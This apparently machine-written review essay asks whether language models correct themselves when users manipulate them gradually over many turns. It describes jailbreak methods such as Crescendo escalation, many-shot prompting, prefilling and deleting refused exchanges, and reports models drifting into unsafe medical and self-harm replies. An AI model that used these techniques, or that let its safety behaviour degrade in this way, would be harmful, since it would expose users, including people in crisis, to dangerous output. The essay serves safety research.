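# Does in-context self-correction protect language models against gradual multi-turn manipulation?

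## Gradual manipulation and self-correction in a conversation

A chat model is a language model trained further to hold a conversation and decline certain requests. It will usually refuse a direct request for help building a weapon, but a user can sometimes get the same material by working up to it over several messages, each a small step from the last. Users with no such plan can also end up in conversations where the model behaves in ways it would not have at the start.

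In either case, when the model writes its next reply, it has the conversation available, including the reply that went wrong. It could, in principle, detect that its behaviour has gradually worsened and correct it unprompted. How often models do this and how much it protects them are empirical questions, and the answers depend heavily on how one defines self-correction and counts failures.

### How earlier replies shape the next one

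A chat model writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. This text, called the context, consists of the developer's instructions, the user's messages so far, and the model's own earlier replies. When the user sends a new message, the software adds it to the end and passes the whole transcript through the model again. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's current guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes sending the full conversation history with each request as the default. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, so at turn ten the model works from ten user messages and nine of its own replies.

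Nothing in the transcript proves that the model wrote those nine replies. Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier assistant messages themselves. Researchers use this in a technique called prefilling, where they put text in the context as if the model had written it and then have the model continue. Anthropic's guide uses the term only for text at the very end of the context, which the model must continue from. Its models after Claude 4.5 reject that kind of prefilling but still accept invented replies earlier in the conversation. Prefilling in the broader sense lets experimenters test how a model responds in a conversation that has already gone wrong.

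In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies within 150 real user conversations. An AI annotator found that 104 of them (14.3%) wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply, such as a made-up fact or a piece of code that no longer fitted. The researchers then took the 96 cases in the three most common categories of error, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, left the user's messages unchanged, and generated new replies. The problem disappeared in every case, which suggests that the content of the earlier replies caused it, rather than their length alone. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler text as though it had written it.

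In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) had already found something similar on ordinary programming and writing tasks. The 15 models they tested averaged 90% when given the full instructions at once and 65% when given the same instructions in pieces, partly because the models relied too heavily on their own earlier, mistaken attempts. Those models are now old, and nobody in either experiment was trying to extract anything harmful, but an attacker could exploit the same tendency.

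### Refusal training and three routes around it

Developers have traditionally used refusal training to teach models to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained this way as either complying fully or refusing outright, depending on the user's intent, and argues that this makes models brittle when the intent is hard to see. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to safe-completions, which trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, so it may give a partial or general answer where the details would be dangerous. Gradual manipulation is a problem for any such training because no single message has to reveal what the user is after. The problem is worse if, as *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) maintains, most safety training uses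 short, single-prompt examples.

An escalation attack starts with a harmless conversation and moves in small steps towards a harmful request. The best-known example is Crescendo, which Russinovich and Salem (2025) describe as exploiting a model's tendency to build on its own previous outputs.

A many-shot attack uses one long prompt instead of a real conversation. The attacker fills the prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The model tends to continue the pattern, and this tendency grows with the number of examples.

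Persona drift is a gradual loss of the trained assistant character during a long conversation. An attacker can cause it deliberately, but it can also happen unintentionally.

Drift, without a qualifier, means any gradual move of the model's behaviour away from what it would do in a fresh conversation. It became a public matter in August 2025, after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT assisted in his suicide. On 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might properly give a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but much later in the same exchange produce an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A spokesperson repeated the point the next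 day, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

OpenAI gave no figures at the time for how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that further training had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It still called recognizing risk that emerges over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

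### Four things called self-correction

In-context self-correction means that a model improves its own earlier output using what is in its context, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). People use "self-correction" for at least four behaviours, which protect the user to very different degrees.

A model may answer the innocent opening questions and then refuse once the conversation turns, before any harm occurs. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, under an automated version of Crescendo, retrained models gave harmful responses 15% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the original models. The retrained models refused when the conversation shifted towards harm, and in the example given they kept refusing afterwards. Refusing at this point is the most desirable outcome, though strictly speaking it isn't self-correction,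 because the model hasn't yet done anything it needs to correct.

A model may also begin to comply and then stop partway through a reply, since each new token depends on the ones already written. The user might be left with a harmless preamble or half a set of instructions. OpenAI also runs classifiers, separate programs that block replies they flag as violating its rules. A reply that a classifier cuts off is not evidence that the model corrected itself.

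A model can also correct itself in a later turn, when its harmful reply is already in the context, by declining to go on or taking back what it wrote. Anthropic tested this in its work on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, by having newer models continue real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. A model treats the earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it, which is why Anthropic compares the task to "steering a ship that's already moving". The test is demanding, but it does not estimate how often the newer model would get into such a position by itself.

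Finally, a model may revise its answer because a user or a program tells it to check. Much of the research on self-correction studies this prompted correction, but a user who is trying to manipulate the model has no reason to ask for a check. The term "intrinsic self-correction" describes where the feedback comes from and does not mean that the model began the check unasked. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, uses the term for methods that prompt a model to produce feedback on its own responses. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) studies a set-up in which one model generates, critiques and revises an answer without outside help. In extrinsic self-correction, humans or stronger models supply the feedback, as *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) explains.

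Spontaneous recovery is a model's return to appropriate behaviour after drift, without being prompted by an instruction or outside check. The model may stop partway through a harmful reply or change course in a later turn. A refusal before any drift does not count.

A refusal that follows a lapse only suggests that a model has recovered. A model that gives harmful output in answer to a veiled question and then refuses a blunt one might have refused that blunt question at any point, and it might comply again if the user returned to the veiled one. To show recovery, an experimenter has to keep the later request comparable to the one that succeeded.

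### Two ways to count a successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a judge, usually another model, finds that the target model gave the harmful output the attacker sought. This is simple to measure for a single prompt, but in a conversation evaluators must also decide what happens after the first success.

The cumulative rate at a given turn is the share of conversations in which any reply up to and including that turn was harmful. The per-turn rate is the share in which the reply at that turn was harmful, whatever came before. Take a single five-turn conversation in which the model gives harmful output at turn 3 and refuses at turns 4 and 5:

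| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | acceptable | acceptable | harmful | refusal | refusal |
| Per-turn rate | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cumulative rate | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The cumulative rate can never fall, because later replies don't remove the harmful one at turn 3. A model that refused from turn 4 onwards and a model that kept supplying harmful material to the end would both score 100%. Only the per-turn rate would show that the first model recovered.

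How much self-correction helps depends on the harm. If the user wanted one dangerous piece of information and got it at turn 3, later refusals help very little. If the user is in distress and the conversation goes on for hours, every further reply can affect them, so a model that recovers at turn 4 still does some good.

The cumulative rate also rises through repetition alone. If a model has a 5% chance of a harmful reply at every turn, regardless of earlier turns, the cumulative rate after 20 turns is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though the chance per turn has not changed. A rising cumulative rate is therefore poor evidence that a conversation has made harmful replies more likely at later turns.

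Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, report both counts for the same conversations. They wrote 500 three-turn scripts in which a user with serious symptoms announces an intention to self-treat, asks for medication guidance, and then asks again in two other ways. (This is persistence more than escalation, since the intention is plain from the start.) Eight models went through every script, and GPT-4o judged the replies, agreeing with the physicians' agreed labels on 94.3% of a sample. The share judged unsafe, for five of the models and for all eight together, was:

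| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Any turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 74.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| All eight models | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% | 71.6% |

Grok 4.3's unsafe rate was lower at the end than at the start, yet more than a third of its conversations contained unsafe guidance at some point. Across all the models, 2,521 conversations were unsafe at turn 2, and 495 of those, about one in five, were safe again at turn 3. No instruction asked for the change, so these may be spontaneous recoveries, but the different wording of the third message could also explain them. Wording had a large effect at turn 2, where the unsafe rate among conversations that had begun safely ranged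 from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the type of follow-up. Another 224 conversations that had begun safely produced their first unsafe reply at turn 3. The per-turn rate nets these changes against each other, so counting recoveries requires following individual conversations. Jamil and Schmitt point out that recovery cannot retract guidance the model has already given.

Most attack studies cannot provide such figures because they generally end the conversation once the attack succeeds. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not directly compare published multi-turn success rates, partly because of differences in stopping rules. The studies also differ in their turn limits, judges, target models and sets of harmful requests.

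Salmani and Lewis continued conversations past the first unsafe reply. They had a second copy of each model play a persistent user with a fixed harmful aim, and a safety classifier labelled every reply. Across three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and two harmful requests, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies. Some conversations may well have recovered, but too few to offset the new lapses. The simulated user's messages grew milder as the conversations went on. After roughly the twentieth reply, the classifier rated about half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the share of safe replies from the models stayed lower and fell further near the end. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the accumulated history matters as well as the latest message,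 though they caution that a mild-looking message can still pursue a harmful aim.

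## How a model corrects itself within its context

The simplest form of self-correction uses the same model three times. The model writes a reply, is prompted to judge it, and is then prompted to answer again with that judgement in its context. Apart from chance variation, the revised reply can differ from the first only because the context now contains the first reply and the judgement of it.

The critic, which supplies the verdict, can be the model itself, another model, a person, or a program that runs the model's code and reports the errors. Researchers often repeat the loop several times and count only the last reply, because in the intended use the user never sees the drafts, unlike in a manipulated conversation, where the user sees all of them.

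### Learning from ranked replies

Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Each example usually pairs a question with a good answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, point out that the self-correction loop instead fills the context with triples: a query, a response, and a reward, which is the critic's score for the response. Developers use data of the same form to train models on people's preferences, and the models learn from bad answers as well as good ones. On this view, self-correction is a kind of preference training that happens inside the context.

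To prove anything about this, they had to shrink the problem a great deal. In their version the query is a list of numbers, x, scaled to length 1. A response is another list, y, and the right response is x multiplied by a fixed matrix that the model doesn't know. The model's current guess is Wx, where W is its own matrix. Suppose the context holds two responses and the critic ranks y₁ above y₂. The Bradley-Terry loss, which comes from a 1952 method for ranking things by paired comparison, is then

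L(W) = −log [ exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) / ( exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) + exp(−‖Wx − y₂‖²) ) ]

Each term ‖Wx − y‖² is the squared distance between the guess and a response. The fraction, which we can call p, is the formula's probability that y₁ is the better response. It is close to 1 when the guess is much nearer to y₁ than to y₂, and the loss shrinks as p grows.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes W slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Here, one step of size η shifts the guess by 2η(1 − p)(y₁ − y₂). This moves the guess away from the response the critic ranked lower and toward the one it ranked higher. The shift is larger when p is low, which means the guess was closer to the lower-ranked response.

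This gradient descent step would normally change the weights. The first theorem is that a single attention layer with two heads can have the same effect in one pass while its weights stay fixed. Attention lets one part of the context draw on the others in a transformer, the type of network behind these models, and each head does so in its own pattern. One head picks out the response with the highest reward. The other averages the responses, weighting each by how close it is to the current guess. The difference between the two is the shift that gradient descent would make. The layer subtracts this shift from the stored responses instead of changing the guess, which has the same effect because the loss depends only on the distances between the guess and the responses.

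The second theorem covers N ranked responses. Its construction performs one step of gradient descent with a stack of N − 1 transformer blocks, each with three attention heads and a small feed-forward network. It uses this many blocks because an attention head can easily find the top item in a list but has trouble finding the fourth or fifth. Each block handles the highest-ranked response remaining and then masks it, so that the next block finds the following one.

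Both theorems show that suitable weights exist for a linear-regression problem in which a "response" is a list of numbers. They don't show that training ever produces those weights, or that a chat model revising a paragraph does anything similar. Wang and colleagues trained a small 20-layer model on the artificial task. It learned to use the ranked responses about as well as explicit gradient descent did, and it performed much worse with only one attention head or without the feed-forward networks. These results fit the construction, but the model was trained for exactly this task.

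There is at least one rival account of how real language models correct themselves. In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied six models on four morality-related tasks. Self-correction prompts shifted the models' internal activity along directions that the researchers could also find by contrasting examples, and adding the shift artificially could change behaviour more than the prompt did. If that is the main mechanism, the request to reconsider may cause much of the correction, and the model may learn rather little from its first reply. An older study, *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024), had already called moral self-correction superficial, because models tended to append text to their earlier output without removing the toxic phrases.

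### When the critic is wrong

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the critic's ranking and has no term for harm, so a wrong ranking produces a step that is just as systematic but in the wrong direction.

In a simple example, replies lie on a line, with a harmful reply at 0 and a safe one at 1, and the conversation so far has pulled the model's guess to 0.3. The formula then gives a probability of about 0.40 that the safe reply is better. If the critic correctly ranks the safe reply higher, a step with η = 0.25 shifts the guess by 2 × 0.25 × 0.60 × (1 − 0), or 0.30, which takes it to 0.60. If the critic ranks the harmful reply higher, the shift is 2 × 0.25 × 0.40 × (0 − 1), or −0.20, and the guess drops to 0.10, closer to the harmful reply than before the correction.

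Self-correction in real models also depends on the critic, whatever the internal mechanism. Wang and colleagues gave Vicuna-7b, a small open model from 2023, multiple-choice questions designed to expose social bias. They then gave it verdicts on its answers, making a chosen fraction of the verdicts wrong. The accuracy of its revised answers rose almost linearly with the accuracy of the verdicts. The model benefited from up to three rounds of revision when the verdicts were correct, but started to get worse after about one round when it judged its own answers.

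This matters for gradual manipulation because a model checking itself normally reads everything the user has done to make the current reply look reasonable. If each reply goes only slightly further than the last, a model that compares its tenth reply with its ninth may find little wrong, even though it would object to the tenth in a new conversation.

Where a reply appears in the conversation can distort a model's judgment of it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge actions such as code changes and tool use. The models judged an action more leniently when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented the identical action in a new context. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve a code change that had followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Telling the model that it had written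 the code had little effect by itself. The bias was strongest when the model really had just produced the action, and giving it more room to reason did not consistently help.

No manipulative user took part in those tests, so they can't tell us how much further a determined one could push the critic. They do suggest that a model is a poor judge of its own last reply even before anyone tries to mislead it. A critic that reads the reply in a fresh context avoids this particular bias, which is one argument for separate checkers. (A model might also carry some internal signal that a reply is harmful and still give the wrong verdict, so a lenient verdict doesn't prove that the signal is missing.)

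### Checking-as-Context

Wang and colleagues reasoned that harmful content is fairly easy to recognise, so models might be able to check their own output well enough to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past refusal training. In their method, Checking-as-Context, the model drafts a reply that the user does not see. A program then prompts the model to judge whether the draft is harmful, adds the judgement to the context and requests a final reply.

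They tested the method on Vicuna-7b and Llama2-7b-chat, both from 2023, with 100 harmful requests and two families of automated attack. GCG attaches computer-generated strings of characters to a request, either tuned to that request or transferred from elsewhere, and AutoDAN surrounds the request with generated instructions. The first version of the defence repeated the original request after the check. The second left the request out and asked the model to refine its answer in light of the check. With up to three rounds of checking, the attack success rates were:

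| Model | Defence | GCG, tuned | GCG, transferred | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | None | 95% | 90% | 91% |
| Vicuna-7b | Check, then repeat the request | 2% | 0% | 88% |
| Vicuna-7b | Check, then ask for a refined answer | 1% | 0% | 29% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | None | 38% | 41% | 12% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | Either version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fall from 95% to 2% is the paper's headline result, and it applies to one model and one attack. The same defence on the same model had almost no effect against AutoDAN. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an instruction in the attack text to disregard what came before, which is reintroduced when the request is repeated after the check. Checking can also be slow. Three rounds of the first version took Vicuna almost eight times as long as answering without a defence.

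The model was prompted to check its reply every time. The prompt's default wording suggested that the reply was harmful and invited the model to agree, which the researchers thought might make the verdicts more accurate. In one of their printed examples, however, the draft already refused to write malicious code, and the model still agreed that the draft was harmful because providing such code can cause harm. It was apparently judging the request instead of the reply. That does no damage when the request is openly harmful, as all 100 were, but in an escalation attack the latest request may look harmless by itself.

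The way researchers judge success can also change such figures greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, but 2.7% according to a model following a scoring guide. Wang and colleagues judged success more carefully than many early studies did, combining text matching with GPT-4's judgement and having people settle the few disagreements.

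Prompted checking has done less well in later tests. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, reports that nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 17.8% of the time on average when the model used self-evaluation, with rates from 0% to 44% depending on the attack. A plain reminder to behave responsibly worked better on that model, with an average success rate of 6.4%. In *REFLECTOR* (2026), prompted self-critique protected one model well against direct jailbreaks but far less well against indirect ones, where the harmful aim is harder to see. Gradual escalation resembles these indirect jailbreaks more than it resembles the attacks in the 2024 experiments.

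A model can also check its reply while writing it. The method in *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) interrupts the model at intervals to have it assess the text so far, which significantly reduced jailbreak success in open models. Past a certain point, extra checks added delay but little safety. Checking during writing could stop a bad reply before the user sees it, but the software still controls when the model checks itself.

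### Self-correction in reasoning tasks

A weak critic is easiest to spot on questions with definite answers, because researchers can count both the right answers a model spoils and the wrong ones it fixes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked several models to review their answers and try again. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, while Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over two rounds. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

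The same loop worked when the researchers used the answer key to stop it at the first correct answer, and GPT-4's score on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. The models could sometimes produce a better answer, but they couldn't detect which answers were wrong.

Those models are long out of date, and the conclusion was disputed early on. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, is zero. But biased prompts and higher temperatures can't fully explain the earlier failures. Huang, Chen and colleagues had tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at a temperature of zero, with a prompt allowing that the answer might be right or wrong, and both models still scored lower after self-correction than before.

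A simple formula explains much of the disagreement. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe a model by the probability C that it keeps a right answer when asked to reconsider and the probability F that it fixes a wrong one. If A is its accuracy before a round, its accuracy afterwards is A × C + (1 − A) × F. Over many rounds, accuracy approaches F / (1 − C + F), whatever the starting accuracy. For example, a model that keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones will end up at 80%, which is a gain if it began at 60% but a loss if it began at 90%.

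The formula fitted eight models well over five rounds. It assumes that C and F stay constant and that the model receives only its latest answer each round. A manipulated conversation breaks both assumptions, because the user is trying to change how the model evaluates its replies and the model receives the whole conversation so far.

More recent models do better, mainly on problems where answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. One task was to find values that make a logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to verify. On this task, prompting Claude Haiku 4.5 for a second attempt raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers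 from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell very slightly. With those figures, the formula for long-run accuracy gives about 34%, almost exactly where the model started. The two strongest models in the study, both versions of Gemini Pro, improved only a little on most tasks, partly because they had fewer errors to fix.

A critic can recognise a blatantly harmful reply without much context, so that task is probably closer to the logic problem. Judging whether the latest of many small steps has gone too far is presumably closer to the multiple-choice questions.

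Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, seem more promising because they often reconsider partway through without being told to. This is the closest thing in the reasoning literature to spontaneous recovery. However, they seldom change their answers. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what eight reasoning models did on maths problems after first reaching an answer. Over 90% of the models' reflections confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The reflections made up between 17% and 48% of the text the models wrote and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

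d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, went through more than a million pieces of reasoning by small models they had trained themselves. Real changes of approach occurred in about 6.3% of them and generally went with lower accuracy. When the researchers prompted the models to reconsider at moments of high uncertainty, though, accuracy on one set of maths problems rose by 8.4 points. The models could make use of a second look but didn't take one at the right moments. In a similar vein, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a wrong first step usually led to a wrong final answer, and *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) that full reasoning often reproduced the wrong answer a model would have given immediately.

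*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models with no special training in reasoning recovered from errors inserted into their working. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 ordinary models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the mistake appeared to be the model's own. The gap was small in reasoning models, and sometimes reversed. Tsui attributes this difference to training data, which is full of corrections for reasoning models but contains almost none for ordinary models.

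Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about some of the same models. When asked directly, most could tell that a passage of reasoning was about a different question. When the researchers inserted the same passage into the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell sharply, by as much as 92%. Instructing the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. In 29 of 30 failures that the researchers read closely, the model reconsidered at some point, but only within the irrelevant line of thought.

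The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Tsui compares how a model handles its own mistake with how it handles a user's mistake, so a model that does equally badly at both shows no gap. On Tsui's hardest problems, one small reasoning model reached the right answer about 49% of the time in either case. Yang, Lee and colleagues compare the model with the same model starting afresh, which is also the comparison that defines drift, and by that standard recovery was poor. Both experiments relied mostly on inserted text and open models, because developers of the leading commercial models generally don't let outsiders write into the model's reasoning. When Tsui tested real mistakes that models had left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, even when the mistakes appeared to come from someone else.

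Reasoning may help models resist pressure more than it helps them recover after giving in. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), eight of nine reasoning models stuck to their answers under sustained pressure significantly better than ordinary chat models, though the advantage was small to moderate. Self-doubt and going along with the user accounted for half of the failures. But if a model's reflections mostly confirm what it has already said, this firmness would help a model that is still refusing at turn five, while it might keep a model that began to comply at turn four from changing course.

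## How attack success changes as a conversation escalates

An escalation attack starts with messages that ask for nothing the model should refuse. By the time a request is plainly harmful, the context already holds several of the model's own replies on the subject. It is hard to measure how much these replies help the attacker, because in most studies the attacker also gets more attempts, the context grows and the requests become more harmful as the conversation gets longer.

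### Crescendo

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced Crescendo and first tested it by hand on ten harmful tasks and seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70b. They made at most four attempts per task. The attack failed on only one of the 70 combinations of task and model, a task on Gemini Ultra.

They then automated the attack, using GPT-4 to write the user's messages and judge the results. For each of 50 harmful tasks, the program ran ten separate conversations of up to ten rounds. The attack succeeded in 56.2% of conversations with GPT-4 and 82.6% with Gemini Pro. At least one of the ten conversations succeeded for 98% of tasks with GPT-4 and 100% with Gemini Pro.

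The abstract, unchanged in the 2025 conference version, reports that Crescendo outperformed earlier attacks by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. Each percentage is the gap in success rates divided by Crescendo's own rate, which is an unusual measure. Crescendo's lead was 16 to 34 percentage points on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates are now a historical baseline.

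When the model refused, the program deleted that exchange from the model's context and tried a different message, up to ten times per conversation. The success rate therefore doesn't count refusals along the way in the model's favor. The deletions also leave only the replies in which the model complied, so its context contains less that could prompt self-correction than it would in an ordinary conversation.

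A defence that worked well against single prompts did much worse against Crescendo. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines a model with circuit breakers, extra training meant to disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. Earlier work had found that unfamiliar single-prompt attacks succeeded against circuit breakers only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. The two figures come from separate studies. The automated scorer also did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, so they repeated five of the attacks by hand as a check. Even so, the gap is too large for scoring alone to explain.

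### Escalation or extra attempts

A long conversation gives the attacker many chances instead of one. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that separates multi-turn attacks into their components, notes that one method may beat another because it has better messages, a better policy for when to retry, or "simply a larger search budget". A sceptic could go further and argue that multi-turn attacks succeed mostly because of the budget. On that view, a multi-turn attack is roughly a single-prompt attack repeated until it works, and the model is about as resistant at turn ten as it was at turn one.

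If the sceptic is right, there is little drift to correct. The model would need to fail less often on each reply, and being able to notice that the conversation had gone wrong would help little.

Crescendo's own results give this view some support. In single conversations, Crescendo's success rate was 40 percentage points above the best rival attack's on Gemini Pro and 16 points above it on GPT-4. When every attack had ten tries at each task, those leads shrank to 8 and 12 points. Part of the shrinkage is inevitable because a rate of 98% or 100% has almost no room to rise, but the other attacks clearly gained a lot from the extra tries.

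Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, a review of 45 multi-turn attack methods (not the *SoK* on attacks and defences in the previous section). They put the same 100 harmful requests to four models in three ways. In the first, the attacker simply asked. In the second, the attacker slightly rephrased the request after each refusal and asked again, up to ten times. In the third, the attacker began with safe, related topics and worked up to the request within ten turns. GPT-4o scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a request counted as a success if any reply scored at least 4.

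| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation | Upper limit for ten fresh attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Asking again raised attack success by 2 to 6 points over the direct request, while escalating raised it by 39 to 62. If only extra attempts mattered, the second and third columns should be much closer. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues conclude that how the attacker organises the conversation contributes to attack success beyond the effect of its length.

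However, the repeated requests were all made in one conversation, so the model's earlier refusals stayed in its context. If models tend to stay consistent with their own replies, as the experiments in the earlier sections suggest, those refusals should make the next one more likely. An attacker who opened a new conversation for each attempt would avoid this effect, but Li, Wulianghai and colleagues did not test that.

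The last column of the table roughly estimates the limit of what such an attacker could achieve. If a direct request succeeds with probability p, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. For GPT-4o, where p is 12%, this is about 72%, almost exactly escalation's success rate. Escalation exceeded the limit only on Llama 3.3 70B, by four percentage points, and with 100 requests that difference could easily be chance.

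The calculation gives an upper limit because it assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If GPT-4o always answered 12 of the requests and never answered the other 88, ten fresh attempts would still succeed on only 12%. The actual rate is presumably between 12% and the upper limit. In the Crescendo experiments, an automated attack called PAIR, which keeps rewriting a prompt, succeeded in 40% of its runs on GPT-4 and on 76% of the tasks within ten runs. Fresh attempts therefore raised the success rate substantially, though not to the formula's limit of over 99%.

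The repeated-request test is evidence against the idea that asking again in the same conversation is enough, at least for these requests. Asking again worked far better in Jamil and Schmitt's medical scripts, so its success depends heavily on the subject and on how the user asks. The test doesn't show how much of escalation's advantage an attacker could match by starting a new conversation.

An older experiment by Russinovich and colleagues avoids the problem by keeping the message fixed and changing only what comes before it. They tried to get Llama 2 70b to write about a swear word and then use it. They measured the probability that its reply would begin with a word that usually signals compliance, so the number of attempts didn't affect the result. For one message, that probability was 36.2% with nothing before it and 99.99% after a single innocuous turn. The experiment covers only one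 model from 2023 and one very mild request, but it shows that earlier turns can change a model's response to an identical message.

Russinovich and colleagues also gave the model its own previous reply one sentence at a time. Compliance generally became more likely with each sentence, except when a sentence acknowledged that the word was controversial. The attack benefits from the model's dependence on its earlier replies, so a caution in one of those replies might help the model resist. This is weak evidence from a single example, but it suggests one way in-context self-correction could work.

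Li, Wulianghai and colleagues also tested whether the order of the messages matters independently of their number. On seven open models, they preceded each of 50 harmful requests with the same number of questions. The questions became steadily more severe, stayed mild, or came in random order. According to the text of the review, steadily increasing severity produced the highest success rate on every model.

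The review's own figures show ties on three of the seven models. On Vicuna-7b and Vicuna-13b, mild questions throughout succeeded as often as escalating ones, at 96% and 100% respectively. On Mistral, a random order matched the escalating order at 100%. On Qwen2, the escalating order led the nearest alternative by four points, or two requests out of 50. Only on Llama 3 was it far ahead of both alternatives, at 82% against 46% and 48%. Order clearly matters for some models, but mild questions alone were enough on the two Vicunas, which is closer to what one would expect if the amount of earlier conversation made the attacks succeed.

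### From one round to the next

The same review breaks success down by round. With severity rising evenly over four rounds, the seven models produced harmful output at these rates:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13b | 84% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Mistral | 80% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| ChatGLM | 12% | 98% | 90% | 96% |
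| Qwen2 | 20% | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 36% | 58% | 72% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 68% |
| Average | 43% | 77% | 83% | 90% |

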